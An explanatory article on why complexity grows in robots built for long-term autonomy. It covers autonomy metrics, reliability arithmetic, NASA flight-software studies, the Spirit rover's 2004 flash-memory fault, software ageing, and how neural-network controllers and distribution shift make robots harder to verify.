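# Managing growing complexity in robots built for long-term autonomy

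## What are long-term autonomy and complexity in a robot?

Long-term autonomy is the operation of a robot over weeks, months or years, in a changing environment, with little or no human help. Mars rovers depend on it because operators on Earth cannot steer them from moment to moment. Robots that patrol offices, carry supplies through hospitals or drive on public roads also depend on it to varying degrees. Complexity here means how hard a system is to understand or verify. The two are difficult to reconcile. A robot that works unattended needs software for many situations, and a growing share of that software consists of trained neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to interpret. But the longer people leave a robot alone, the more they need to know in advance how it will behave.

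The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) designs and tests robots for space and the deep sea. Straube, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) at DFKI wrote in *The Challenge of Autonomy* that the more engineers use mechanisms with high internal complexity, such as deep neural learning, the more they need methods for making the systems transparent. The same systems must work "robustly and safely over a long period of time" on the Moon or Mars.

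### Autonomy that lasts

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford University textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes autonomy from automation by the need to make decisions. A welding robot in a car factory may run for years without being autonomous in this sense, because engineers design the workspace together with the robot so that it meets few surprises, and they plan responses to most of those in advance. An autonomous robot has to choose what to do in surroundings that nobody arranged for it.

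Kunze, Hawes and colleagues (2018) left factory robots out of their survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy*, because if engineers have a full model of the robot and it works in a completely known, static place, long-term autonomy reduces to robustness: the robot just has to keep running. Elsewhere, the environment changes at several speeds. People walk through the camera's view, furniture moves between visits, and over months plants grow and surfaces wear. Robots also encounter objects no one anticipated, and users change their minds about what the robot is for.

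Kunze and colleagues describe long-term autonomy as lasting weeks, months or years. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) sets the threshold for indoor service robots at several weeks of continuous operation. STRANDS was a joint project of European universities that put mobile robots into offices and a large care facility for the elderly. The paper explicitly defines its threshold relative to the state of the art at the time. A threshold of weeks would be too low for a planetary rover, since NASA's Opportunity had passed its 5,000th day on Mars by 2018.

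"Little or no human help" is the vague part of the definition. A hospital delivery robot may drive itself everywhere and still need somebody to load it, confirm receipt and rescue it when a trip fails. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, simulated this support work using 33,079 transport requests from a hospital in Freiburg. Two robots needed 56.4 minutes of staff support a day per 100 beds, and the transport staff had 11.5 minutes less usable idle time than without robots. These figures depend on the staffing they assumed, but they are a good reason to ask who does the remaining work when a robot is called autonomous. Straube and colleagues suggest judging autonomy function by function, since the same robot can work alone in one situation and need help in another.

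Researchers also want robots to do more than stay operational. Hawes and colleagues distinguish robots that merely survive from those that improve with experience. They argue that designers cannot anticipate every situation, but a robot that runs for weeks collects data on the situations it meets and can use that data to become more robust and so run longer. One STRANDS component fitted repeating cycles to scattered observations, such as whether a door was open, to predict the door's state at a later hour. Hospitals have similar cycles. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Diligent's Robots Are Making a Difference in Texas Hospitals*, Andrea Thomaz, founder of Diligent Robotics, explains that the back hallway is a better route at noon than the one past the cafeteria.

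STRANDS measured endurance in two ways. Total system lifetime is the time for which the system remains available for autonomous operation. The clock goes back to zero after a failure from which the robot cannot recover, or after an expert has to step in unasked to do something that users on site could not easily do. Autonomy percentage is the share of the permitted working time that the robot spends on tasks:

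autonomy percentage = 100 × (time spent on tasks ÷ time permitted for autonomous operation)

The project needed to measure both total system lifetime and autonomy percentage, because a robot can have a long system lifetime while doing nothing. Suppose a hospital lets a delivery robot work ten hours a day for 20 days, and the robot spends 90 of those 200 hours on deliveries. Its autonomy percentage is 45. If a technician has to restart a frozen program after 12 days, the count of its system lifetime goes back to zero, but the count continues if a porter pushes the robot clear of a bed because its screen displayed a request for help. Total system lifetime is therefore a less strict measure than a count of interventions, which includes every occasion when a person has to help, restart or correct a robot. The project's longest run, which lasted 28 days, may have included some of this help. Neither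 measure records how well the robot made its deliveries.

More recent measures differ enough to make comparison difficult. *Habilis-β* (2026), which presents a neural-network controller, applies a stricter rule, counting every time-out and emergency stop as an intervention, but its runs typically last one hour, which leaves little time for problems that develop slowly. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends logging missed dockings, network drops and drifting clocks over long deployments, which expose reliability gaps and maintenance burdens that short trials rarely reveal. A high share of autonomous operation can also coexist with long periods of inactivity. *MOSAIC* (2026) reports an autonomy ratio of 86 per cent for a team of robots in a field test for lunar missions, but also a downtime of 52 per cent, during which robots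 contributed nothing to the mission's progress. Excluding one robot whose status the software had mislabelled, downtime was 37.8 per cent.

### The parts of a robot

A hospital delivery robot has most of the parts that matter here. Moxi, for example, has wheels and an arm, and carries medicines and laboratory samples. According to its maker, Diligent Robotics (2026), Moxi works in more than 25 American hospitals, and the newest version runs for up to nine hours on a charge. A nurse on the fourth floor might place a blood sample in such a robot's drawer and send it to a laboratory in the basement.

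A robot first collects data from its sensors. Cameras record images, a laser scanner measures the distance to walls and people, and sensors in the motors measure how far the wheels have turned. Software then converts this data into information the robot can use, such as that a door is open or that a person is two metres ahead. The STRANDS robots had a laser scanner in the base and two depth cameras, one pointing down to detect obstacles and one on a swivelling mount above the head.

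The robot must also estimate its own position, which roboticists call localisation. The STRANDS robots built a map of the walls beforehand. During operation, the software kept many guesses about the robot's position and favoured those that best matched the current laser scan. Each time the robot docked at its charger, whose location was known, the software reset the position estimate, so errors could build up only between charges. A lift makes localisation harder for the hospital robot, because the corridor outside the doors may look much the same on every floor.

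Planning happens at several levels. A scheduler picks the next task. In the STRANDS project, every task, including charging the battery and backing up the database, had a place, a maximum duration and a time window. A route planner then finds a way through a network of known places, for instance from one side of a door to the other, and a local planner steers around obstacles such as a parked trolley. Control turns the resulting path into motor commands and corrects them continually as wheels slip or the load shifts.

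A robot's bottom layer is its hardware, such as motors, batteries, computers and cables, and over years even the supply of that hardware is uncertain. Diligent built the first Moxi on a mobile base from another company, Fetch Robotics. Fetch's owner began winding down its mobile-robot business in 2025, and another firm bought the division the following April, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). Diligent designed Moxi 2.0 to work with either the old base or a different one.

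Gammelli and colleagues think of a robot as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as the lines between them. They find this more useful than a loop of sensing, planning and acting because the components run at different speeds. In their example, a small drone, object detection handles about 30 camera images a second, the three-dimensional map updates twice a second, the path planner runs ten times a second and the flight controller runs about 200 times a second. Each component uses the latest data it has, some of which is already old.

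The connections between parts also allow a failure in one to cause a failure in another. Hawes and colleagues found that navigation was a major factor in how long a robot could run, because a robot that gets stuck behind an obstacle after a path-planning failure cannot get back to its charger, and its battery runs out.

### Where neural networks come in

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple calculations, with many adjustable values called parameters. A training program, rather than a person, adjusts these values little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. In the hospital robot, a network might take a camera image and output the positions of the people in it, while conventional programs do everything else.

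Networks can also choose a robot's actions. A policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does, and it is often, but not always, a network. Kunze and colleagues describe an early case, a car whose network had learned from human drivers to turn an image of the road into a steering curve. The car drove about 6,000 miles on public roads over six months, 98.2 per cent of them autonomously.

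Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a modern robot policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation at time t, oₜ, consists of camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's joint positions. Aₜ is a short sequence of future actions, and the policy π assigns probabilities to the possible sequences. Given the instruction "put the tube in the top drawer", the policy would output the next stretch of arm movement, then take in new images and continue.

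Such a policy is a vision-language-action model if developers start with a network trained on images and text, mostly from the internet, and train it further to output robot movements. The term dates from a model called RT-2. Its predecessor, RT-1, had 35 million parameters. Most of the recent models have between three and seven billion, though a newer group stays below one billion to run on consumer hardware. Some of these systems are end-to-end, meaning that developers train one network to turn sensor data into actions, without separately written parts in between. Gammelli and colleagues point out that the robot still has to do sensing, planning and control to some degree. However, the boundaries between these steps disappear, so an engineer can no longer look at the output of one before it reaches the next.

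### What complexity means, and how to count it

NASA (2009) defined complexity as "how hard something is to understand or verify" in a study of flight software, the programs that run aboard spacecraft. The agency commissioned the study after software problems in a variety of missions. Under this definition, complexity depends partly on the observer. A program for pointing a spacecraft looks more orderly to an engineer who knows control theory than to a colleague without that training. The difficulty of verification depends less on the observer, because most modern flight software has too many states, and transitions between them, for anyone to test them all.

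The study then separates what the task demands from what the designers add. Essential complexity comes from the requirements. A hospital robot has to share corridors with patients and ride the lift, and no clever programming will change that. Incidental complexity comes from choices made in building the system, as when two programs on the robot store positions in different formats and a third has to translate between them. (NASA mostly prefers the phrase "essential functionality", on the ground that a required function may be quite simple.)

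Essential complexity can be moved, but removing it means giving up a requirement. If the hospital robot's developers drop the software that frees it from a tight corner, porters will have to free it every week for as long as it is in service. The boundary between essential and other complexity is not firm, because requirements are choices. NASA gives the example of requiring 99 per cent of a mission's scientific data, which can lead to many redundant, cross-connected boxes and a steep rise in software testing. If the scientists could accept less data, much of that complexity would not be essential.

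No single number captures any of this. Lines of code are the easiest to count, and NASA used them to track growth, but it warned that short programs can be very complex and long ones very simple. The counts are also unreliable, because some projects include comments, borrowed libraries or automatically generated code and others do not. The NASA study itself lists the F-22 fighter at 1.7 million lines in one place and 2.5 million in another.

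Counting interacting parts gives a better indication of how hard a system is to understand. The study draws on the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who described complexity in terms of the number of variables and how strongly they depend on one another. On some spacecraft, the antenna cannot point at Earth while the camera points at its target, and the heaters must be off while the thrusters fire because otherwise the power supply trips. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and twenty parts can form 190, so the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. The design determines how many of these interactions actually occur, so a large system with clearly separated parts can be easier to understand than a small one without that separation.

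The number of parameters measures the size of a learned function. A line count misses almost all of this, because a short program can run a network with billions of parameters. Some older software measures have the same problem. Cyclomatic complexity, for example, counts the independent paths through a program and is a good guide to how much testing it needs, but it would rate a typical network as trivially simple, because the network performs the same kind of arithmetic on every input with hardly any branching. Parameter counts reveal little about behaviour, because two networks of equal size can behave quite differently after different training. An engineer who knows that a network has three billion parameters still knows very little about what it will do at a blocked lift door.

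In some areas of NASA, flight software grew by a factor of ten every ten years. The Viking landers' mission of 1975 had about 5,000 lines of code, and the Mars Exploration Rovers, one of which was Opportunity, had 555,000. The increase between those two missions is roughly fivefold per decade, so the tenfold rate is best taken as a rough trend that depends on the starting point. The trend for crewed spacecraft is based on only three data points. Software grew where missions became more ambitious, and several NASA centres showed no growth at all. Engineers at Goddard Space Flight Center had expected none there, since many of their missions were similar to one another.

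NASA called flight software a "complexity sponge" because it readily absorbs whatever designers learn or decide late in a project. Processors had become cheap, light and power-efficient, which made software the most cost-effective place for new functions. The study also gives three reasons related to autonomy. Some events happen too fast for a human to respond, especially across interplanetary distances; many spacecraft are out of contact for hours or days; and the radio link's limited capacity means some data must be processed on board. A hospital robot faces a milder version of this situation. A bed can roll out of a side room faster than a remote operator could react, and hospital Wi-Fi has dead zones, so Moxi runs all its safety and autonomy functions on board.

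A robot that works alone needs more software functions, including those that detect faults and recover from them. NASA found this fault-protection software to be among the hardest to specify, design and test. Most new functions add fault checks, and the work of testing these checks usually grows faster than their number because the possible paths to failure can multiply.

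## Why does complexity matter more the longer a robot runs?

Each part of a robot can fail, and a longer run gives every part more time to do so. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the probability that a part works without failure for a time t is

R(t) = exp(−t ÷ MTBF)

Here exp is the exponential function, and MTBF is the mean operating time between failures. A part with an MTBF of 10,000 hours, a little over a year of continuous running, has a 93 per cent chance of running for a 30-day month without failing. Its chance of lasting 10,000 hours is only 37 per cent, so an MTBF is not a guaranteed lifetime.

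### Many parts and many hours

A part's failure rate is one divided by its mean time between failures (MTBF). Lecture slides from the University of Illinois, *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, show that when a system needs every one of its parts, their failure rates add. If a hospital delivery robot has 50 such parts, each with an MTBF of 10,000 hours, it will fail once every 200 hours on average. Its chance of running for a month (720 hours) without a failure is exp(−720 ÷ 200), or about 3 per cent. But it has a 95 per cent chance of finishing a ten-hour demonstration, so a demonstration would probably not reveal the problem. For a 90 per cent chance of a failure-free month, each part would need an MTBF of about 340,000 hours, or 39 years.

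Backup parts help less over long runs than over short ones. In a common arrangement, three identical units do the same job, and the system works as long as at least two of them work. If each unit has a mean time between failures of 10,000 hours, the trio has a 98.6 per cent chance of surviving a month, against 93 per cent for a single unit. After a year without repairs, the trio's chance is 38 per cent and the single unit's is 42 per cent. By then each unit is more likely to have failed than not, and it is even less likely that two of the three still work. The trio keeps its advantage only if somebody replaces failed units during the run.

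Adding failure rates in this way assumes that parts fail independently and that the system stops at the first failure, according to *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* in NIST's engineering handbook. But many real failures only make a robot worse at its job. The Mars rover Spirit lost the use of a front wheel in 2006 and was still driving three years later, backwards, dragging the wheel. Parts also don't fail independently when they share a power supply, a source of heat or a design flaw. Shared causes make backups less useful. They also make failures cluster, so failure-free months may be somewhat more common than the formula predicts. The main computer of another rover, Curiosity, broke down in 2013. *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, NASA's account, describes the backup's reliability as questionable because it had the same software and the same kind of memory.

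The failure rate is rarely constant over a robot's whole life. It is often high at first, while faulty parts fail, then fairly flat, then high again as parts wear out. According to the US Army Corps of Engineers technical letter *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), the exponential formula fits only the flat middle period, although the failure rates of parts still add together in the other two. Curiosity's trouble came from a memory chip that should have survived 100,000 erasures. Engineers had erased it about 12 times before launch, and the rover erased it another 38 times afterward.

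### Many repetitions

For a robot that repeats one task, counting attempts makes more sense than counting hours. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts produce n × (1 − p) failures on average, and the chance of no failures is pⁿ. A robot arm that picks up objects with 98 per cent success will fail about 20 times in 1,000 picks, and its chance of a perfect run is around one in 600 million. Raising the success rate by less than two percentage points, to 99.99 per cent, cuts the average number of failures by a factor of 200 and gives the arm about a 90 per cent chance of completing all 1,000 picks without a failure.

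Recent learned policies have success rates closer to 98 per cent than to 99.99 per cent. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained policies for five manipulation tasks on fleets of up to 96 robots and reached success rates between 93.3 and 99.2 per cent. The best of these would fail about eight times in 1,000 attempts. Each rate comes from 120 trials, which is far too few to establish a failure rate of one in 10,000.

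Attempts are not always independent, because one mistake can cause later ones. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays Mahjong, a game with many small tiles, against people. If the robot misreads a tile, its record of the game becomes wrong, and its later decisions may be wrong too, even if it sees and grips every later tile correctly. The robot therefore updates its record only after touch sensors have confirmed a move. With retries, it gripped tiles 99.8 per cent of the time, yet it finished only 89.3 per cent of 122 games without human help. Failed grasps alone could explain that gap if a game took about 57 grasps, though errors in perception and unexpected moves by the human players can also disrupt a game.

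Most robot benchmarks last only seconds or minutes, which is too short to show such effects, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

### Failing often but recovering quickly

A failure does less damage if the robot is soon working again. Availability is the share of time for which a system is in working order:

availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + average repair time)

If the robot that fails every 200 hours waits ten hours overnight for a technician each time, its availability is 95 per cent, and it loses about 34 hours a month. If it can restart itself in six minutes, its availability rises to 99.95 per cent, and it loses about 22 minutes a month. To get the same availability with ten-hour repairs, its developers would have to raise the MTBF a hundredfold, to 20,000 hours.

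*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a real run with 96 robots in which a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours per robot. Faults nevertheless took up only 1.3 per cent of total robot time, or roughly 27 minutes per fault. The control software restarted failed programs on the affected robot while the others kept working. The setting was favourable because operators were on hand to reset the workspaces and no robot depended on its neighbours.

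Availability is a poor measure where a single failure can be permanent. A rover that works perfectly for two years and then permanently loses contact with Earth has had excellent availability until then. Availability also doesn't account for the additional software that fast recovery usually requires.

### Defects that wait for the right conditions

That additional software has its own defects, some of which survive any realistic amount of testing. NASA's 2009 study of flight software estimated that an exceptionally good development process leaves one defect per 10,000 lines of code, or about 100 in a million lines. Elsewhere the study assumes one defect per 1,000 lines for a good team with a very good process, or 1,000 in a million. If defects become ten times rarer with each step up in severity, about 900 of those 1,000 are benign, 90 are of medium severity and nine could end a mission.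 These rates are rules of thumb, and they differ tenfold depending on what counts as good practice. At either rate, more code means more defects, and the computer scientist Lui Sha has proposed a model in which reliability falls as complexity rises.

Code does not wear out as a bearing does. A defect does nothing until the robot gets into the particular situation that triggers it, but a longer run brings more situations. (Neural networks add failures that no line of code explains, because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations they were trained on and those they now meet.)

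Combinations of defects are even harder to find. Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the Mars rovers, points out in an appendix to the study that 100 defects can form nearly 10,000 ordered pairs, too many to test systematically. If, for illustration, each pair had a one in 100 million chance of causing a failure in any hour, a day-long test would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of revealing at least one such failure. A robot that ran for a year would have a 58 per cent chance of suffering at least one.

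Holzmann's main example is the loss of Mars Global Surveyor, an orbiter. A settings update reached only one of its two computers. During the correction, one value went to the wrong place in memory and overwrote a setting needed to point the antenna at Earth. Nothing happened for months. Then the spacecraft moved its solar panels to their winter position, as it did every year, and an incorrect value for the panels' stopping point triggered a fault. The software went into a safe mode and turned the panels towards the Sun. This also put the batteries in sunlight, and the fault-protection software mistook the heat for a sign of overcharging. The spacecraft could neither charge its batteries nor communicate with Earth, and the mission was over within hours.

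Holzmann argues that removing any one of these small problems would have prevented the loss. The fault protection contributed to the loss even though it worked as designed. This is a serious objection to the idea that engineers can make a long mission safe just by adding more protective software.

Opportunities for this kind of error have grown with the software. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, launched in 2005, had more than 20,000 settings that could each cause the loss of the mission if wrong, according to its former chief systems engineer, Jolly, in *Is Software Broken?* Mars Odyssey, launched in 2001, had a few thousand. Jolly and other engineers at Lockheed Martin reviewed around 130 causes of software trouble in spacecraft projects and found that most came from a poor understanding of what a function or an interface between parts had to do, rather than from coding errors.

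### Failures that build up

Other failures develop simply because a program keeps running. *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (2018) defines software ageing as a gradual loss of performance or rise in the failure rate as a program runs. The usual cause is accumulation. In a memory leak, for example, a program repeatedly reserves memory and does not release it. If a robot's navigation program leaks one kilobyte a second, it loses 3.6 megabytes in an hour-long test, which nobody is likely to notice. A robot with four gigabytes to spare would run out after 46 days. Unreleased locks and leftover files can also accumulate.

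Researchers have found software ageing in web servers, Android phones and long-running object-detection programs, a kind of software many robots use. Code written by AI ages too. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) ran four applications generated by large language models under long workloads, and memory use rose in all of them. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) concludes that a program can pass its functional tests and still be unsuitable for long operation.

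The standard remedy is a planned restart, called software rejuvenation, which returns the program to a clean state before memory runs out. *Software Micro-Rejuvenation for Android Mobile Systems* (2021) notes that this works without anyone finding the underlying bug, which is often difficult because such bugs tend to appear only in the long term. Restarting causes some downtime, about 0.14 per cent of the day for a hospital robot that restarts for two minutes each night at its charger.

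Planned restarts make sense only because a program's failure rate rises as it ages. If the rate were constant, a program that had been running for a month would be no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that had just started, and restarting it would achieve nothing. Restarts clear only working memory, so files on disk and hardware damage remain.

Worn hardware can give a robot wrong information long before anything breaks. A robot that estimates distance by counting wheel turns multiplies the count by the wheels' circumference. If wheels 20 centimetres across lose two millimetres of diameter, the robot overestimates every distance by about one per cent, or a metre in a 100-metre corridor. Cameras that shift in their mounts and clocks that drift cause similar errors. How hard a robot has worked matters as well as its age. *Profit Maximization for a Robotics-as-a-Service Model* (2025),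 a mathematical model of a robot rental business, makes the risk of breakdown depend on both, so two robots of the same age can be due for replacement at different times.

Nobody can replace a worn part on Mars, so engineers have to work around the wear. By 2009, they were dealing with various symptoms of ageing on both Spirit and its twin, Opportunity, according to JPL's *Team Continues Analyzing Spirit Computer Reboots and Amnesia Events*. Opportunity later had trouble with its flash memory, which keeps data while the power is off. JPL's *Rover Amnesia Event Follows Latest Memory Reformatting* (2015) reports that operators reformatted the memory in March 2015, but the problem returned a week later.

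### The Spirit flash-memory fault of 2004

Spirit had suffered a much more dangerous memory problem, this one in its software, when it was almost new. The rover landed on 4 January 2004 and stopped communicating normally on 21 January, its 18th Martian day, or sol. JPL engineers Reeves and Neilson explain the failure in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*.

Spirit kept its data as files in flash memory. Whenever the computer started, a commercial software library read the file directories and built a table of them in working memory. When the rover deleted a file, the library freed the space in flash but kept the file's entry in the table, so the table's size depended on the largest number of files each directory had ever held. Spirit had been accumulating files since launch, including hundreds during the seven-month flight to Mars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but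 Not Enough Memory*.

Two incorrect settings made this dangerous. The library could use all of the shared working memory because nobody had set a limit. When no memory was left, the system silently suspended the program that had requested more, instead of returning an error.

On sol 18, a test of an instrument motor created many new files. Memory ran out and a program froze. A health monitor detected the frozen program and restarted the computer, as it was supposed to. But the files were still in flash, so the computer rebuilt the same oversized table, and the next attempt to create a file froze the program again. By the following day, the computer was probably restarting in a continuous loop. It restarted more than 130 times. The frozen program also blocked access to the file system, which the shutdown routine needed, so Spirit stayed on at night and drained its batteries.

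The operators first blamed bad weather at their ground station in Australia. They did not receive data showing the many restarts until sol 20. That night the batteries ran so low that a protective circuit disconnected them. On sol 21, the team sent a command that the rover's hardware could process without its software. The command made the computer start without the flash memory and use a small, empty file system in working memory instead. This broke the loop, but the team had to repeat the command every morning because the setting disappeared whenever the power went off. On sol 27 they deleted many of the old files along with their directories, which did release the memory, and the computer started normally. They erased and reformatted the flash memory on sol 32, and Spirit returned to scientific work a day later.

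JPL had tested the rovers extensively, but the test computers held fewer files than Spirit did on its first day on Mars, because the testers had not repeated every manoeuvre and radio session of the flight. The tests also produced less data than the real mission, and the data were less varied. Reeves and Neilson doubt that anything except a test longer than 11 sols would have exposed the fault, and the schedule had no room for one. This seems a little generous, because they also report that the leak was visible in data from one of the tests, but nobody had looked at those data. Some of the programmers knew that the library could keep claiming memory, but they never finished investigating it because other work took priority.

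Afterwards the operators monitored free memory and planned to stop all activities if it fell to 800 kilobytes. New software in April 2004 removed the entries for deleted files at each start and switched to the mode without flash after repeated restarts. The team decided against the most obvious correction, a fixed limit on the library's memory, because they feared it might expose other unexplored behaviour, and testing for this would have taken too long.

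Nine years later, a faulty memory chip caused a similar emergency on Curiosity. Several programs hung, and the computer could not turn itself off to let the batteries recharge. The rover's watchdog timers restart the computer if the software stops resetting them, but the software kept resetting them despite the hung programs. According to *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, the rover could have run out of power within three to six days. Controllers switched to the backup computer within 16 hours of the first error message, and JPL later added a timer that limits how long the computer can stay on.

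## What changes when neural networks replace written code?

A fairly small neural network can replace a great deal of written code. In 2026 the humanoid robot company Figure presented a control system called Helix 02. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, one of its neural networks, with 10 million parameters, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. This made the robot simpler by line count, but probably not easier to understand or verify, because engineers cannot read the parameters the way they could read the C++.

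Helix 02 has three layers that run at different speeds. System 2, the slowest, takes in the scene and an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter" and outputs a goal. The goal is a set of numbers that acquire their meaning during training, so a person would learn very little from reading them. System 1 combines the goal with data from cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and sensors in the joints, and outputs targets for every joint 200 times a second. System 0, the network that replaced the C++, turns those targets into motor commands that also keep the robot balanced. It runs 1,000 times a second, so it can adjust a movement five times before the next targets arrive.

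Figure trained System 0 to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, so nobody had to write rules for walking, turning or crouching. The company used over 200,000 simulated environments in parallel and varied their conditions widely so that the network would also work on real robots, which never quite match a simulation.

In Figure's demonstration, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in 61 actions over four minutes, and closes a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, and that it is unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen.

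### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Suppose a humanoid leans too far forward whenever it carries a heavy crate. If the controller is written code, an engineer can look for the lines that compute the lean, correct a wrong constant and check what else uses it. In a network like System 0, the cause might be spread over millions of numbers with no names or comments. The engineers could add recordings of people carrying crates and retrain the network, but they would then have to test a new set of numbers.

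Straube and colleagues trace the loss of transparency to exactly this. The basis for a network's decisions lies in the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons, and in networks of today's size that information is hard to extract. (Interpretability researchers are trying.)

Written code can also contain hidden faults, as Spirit's did. But after the rover failed, engineers could explain the whole sequence of events and write a fix for the cause. With a learned controller, they may be able to reproduce a failure without ever being able to explain it in that way.

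Software that plans with explicit rules allows some checks before the robot moves. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation at Brown University, Quartey (2026) gives the example of a robot carrying a book from a table to a sofa. The planner's description of the action "pick up" includes what must be true beforehand (the gripper is free and the book is within reach) and what will be true afterwards (the robot is holding the book, which is no longer on the table). The planner can use such descriptions to check that each step makes the next one possible. A learned policy may produce good movements without any such description, which is why Quartey concludes that learned policies provide only "weak guarantees about what will happen and why". However, engineers have traditionally had to write the descriptions for each setting, and a plan that is correct according to its descriptions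 still fails if they don't match the room.

### A change in one place alters behaviour elsewhere

Programmers usually divide code into parts with clear boundaries so that they can change one part without disturbing the others. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by engineers at Google, argues that machine learning erodes these boundaries. It uses the idea of technical debt, the long-term cost of moving fast in software development, to list the problems peculiar to systems that learn from data, and calls the central one "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

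A model combines many input signals, and training sets each signal's weight based on all the others. If the typical values of one signal change, the best weights for the others may change too. Adding or removing a signal can also change the best weights, as can changing the training settings or the choice of data.

Sculley and colleagues warn that quietly correcting a faulty signal can make a model perform worse if the model has adapted to the fault. In a robot arm, for instance, the depth camera might report every object as two centimetres closer than it is. A policy trained with this camera learns to reach two centimetres beyond the reported position, and it works well. If a technician then notices the error and recalibrates the camera, every reading is correct, but the gripper overshoots every object by two centimetres.

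"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" also describes correction cascades. Say a company fits its robot arms with a new gripper and, to avoid retraining the whole policy, trains a small second model to adjust the policy's outputs. A year later it adds a third model for a new kind of package. If engineers then improve the original policy, the robot may get worse, because the later models still compensate for errors that the policy no longer makes.

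This argument is based on experience with Google's systems rather than on measurements, and most of its examples come from online products. Its best-known figure is a rough illustration: a mature system might be at most 5 per cent machine-learning code and at least 95 per cent "glue code" that moves data in and out of the models. The problem is probably worse in robots, because wear also changes their input signals.

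### Networks inside a large program

Driving software can still contain a lot of written code around its neural networks. In *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) examined version 5.0 of Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. They counted 28 machine-learning models in 621,324 lines of code. The models recognised traffic lights, lanes and obstacles and predicted where other road users would go.

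Recognising traffic lights alone took several neural networks and a good deal of written code. The software first used a detailed map to work out where to expect a light. One network then found the light in the camera image and drew a box around it. The software chose one of three other networks, depending on whether the light was horizontal, vertical or square, and that network gave a probability for each colour. If no probability exceeded 0.5, the result was "unknown". Finally, written code compared the result with those from a moment earlier. This code could fill in a missing colour, and it included the rule that a yellow light does not turn green next.

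Each of these pieces of code made sense, and together they made the networks' results more reliable, but they also tied the code to the networks. Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues explain in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2018) that the confidence scores of such networks are typically not calibrated, so a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50 per cent chance of being right. If Baidu's engineers had retrained the colour network and the new version had been just as accurate but given lower scores, the car would have reported "unknown" more often, even with the same code. Peng and colleagues warn that developers have to update code and models together, or they may introduce bugs.

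Apollo's automated tests covered only 21.5 per cent of this code's lines and 13.3 per cent of its branches, the points where a program can go one way or another. Peng and colleagues consider this understandable in a system under active development, where much of the effort goes into training and testing the models. But they also note that testing a model by itself does not show how it behaves with the others.

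Those numbers describe a version of Apollo that is now more than six years old. The review *Moving Forward* (2024) reports that version 9.0 still had separate modules, with newer networks in some of them. The closest recent counterpart to the Apollo study, *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025), looks at faults rather than design. It collected 885 bugs from 80 robot software projects and traced them to 18 causes in 13 kinds of component. Developers who replace some of a robot's code with networks evidently still have many ordinary bugs to fix.

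### When the world no longer matches the training data

A neural network gives an output for any image, including one unlike anything in its training data. Sünderhauf and colleagues describe how a robot's surroundings change between day and night, summer and winter, and an office's working hours and its evenings. Robots also encounter objects that were not in their training data. The most dangerous result is a false detection with a high confidence score, because nothing in the output distinguishes it from a correct one.

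Such distribution shift tends to grow over a long deployment. A hospital robot trained in June will have to work on dark winter afternoons, and the hospital will buy new beds that look different. The robot changes too, as its cameras slip in their mounts and its joints loosen.

Researchers have begun to measure the effect on vision-language-action models. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects according to verbal instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) repeats the tasks while changing one condition at a time, and a related test rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly available models on all three tests. Four were vision-language-action models, and the other two also used learned predictions of video. The table gives the average success rate for each condition and the range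 across the six models.

| What changed | Average success (%) | Lowest to highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.4 | 96.5–98.1 |
| Lighting | 95.4 | 93.7–98.5 |
| Background | 87.8 | 66.6–95.8 |
| Image noise | 82.5 | 67.2–90.2 |
| Layout of objects | 80.0 | 74.9–86.5 |
| Wording of the instruction | 70.9 | 51.2–82.2 |
| Arm's starting pose | 60.4 | 38.4–75.1 |
| Camera view | 58.3 | 40.2–72.7 |

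The models failed in about 3 of 100 attempts when nothing was changed and in about 42 of 100 when the camera view was changed. Changes in lighting had little effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks handle changes in appearance fairly well, but that a new camera view alters the relation between what is in the image and where the hand has to go. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that these models work from flat images without information about the camera's position and so adapt too closely to the viewpoints in their training data.

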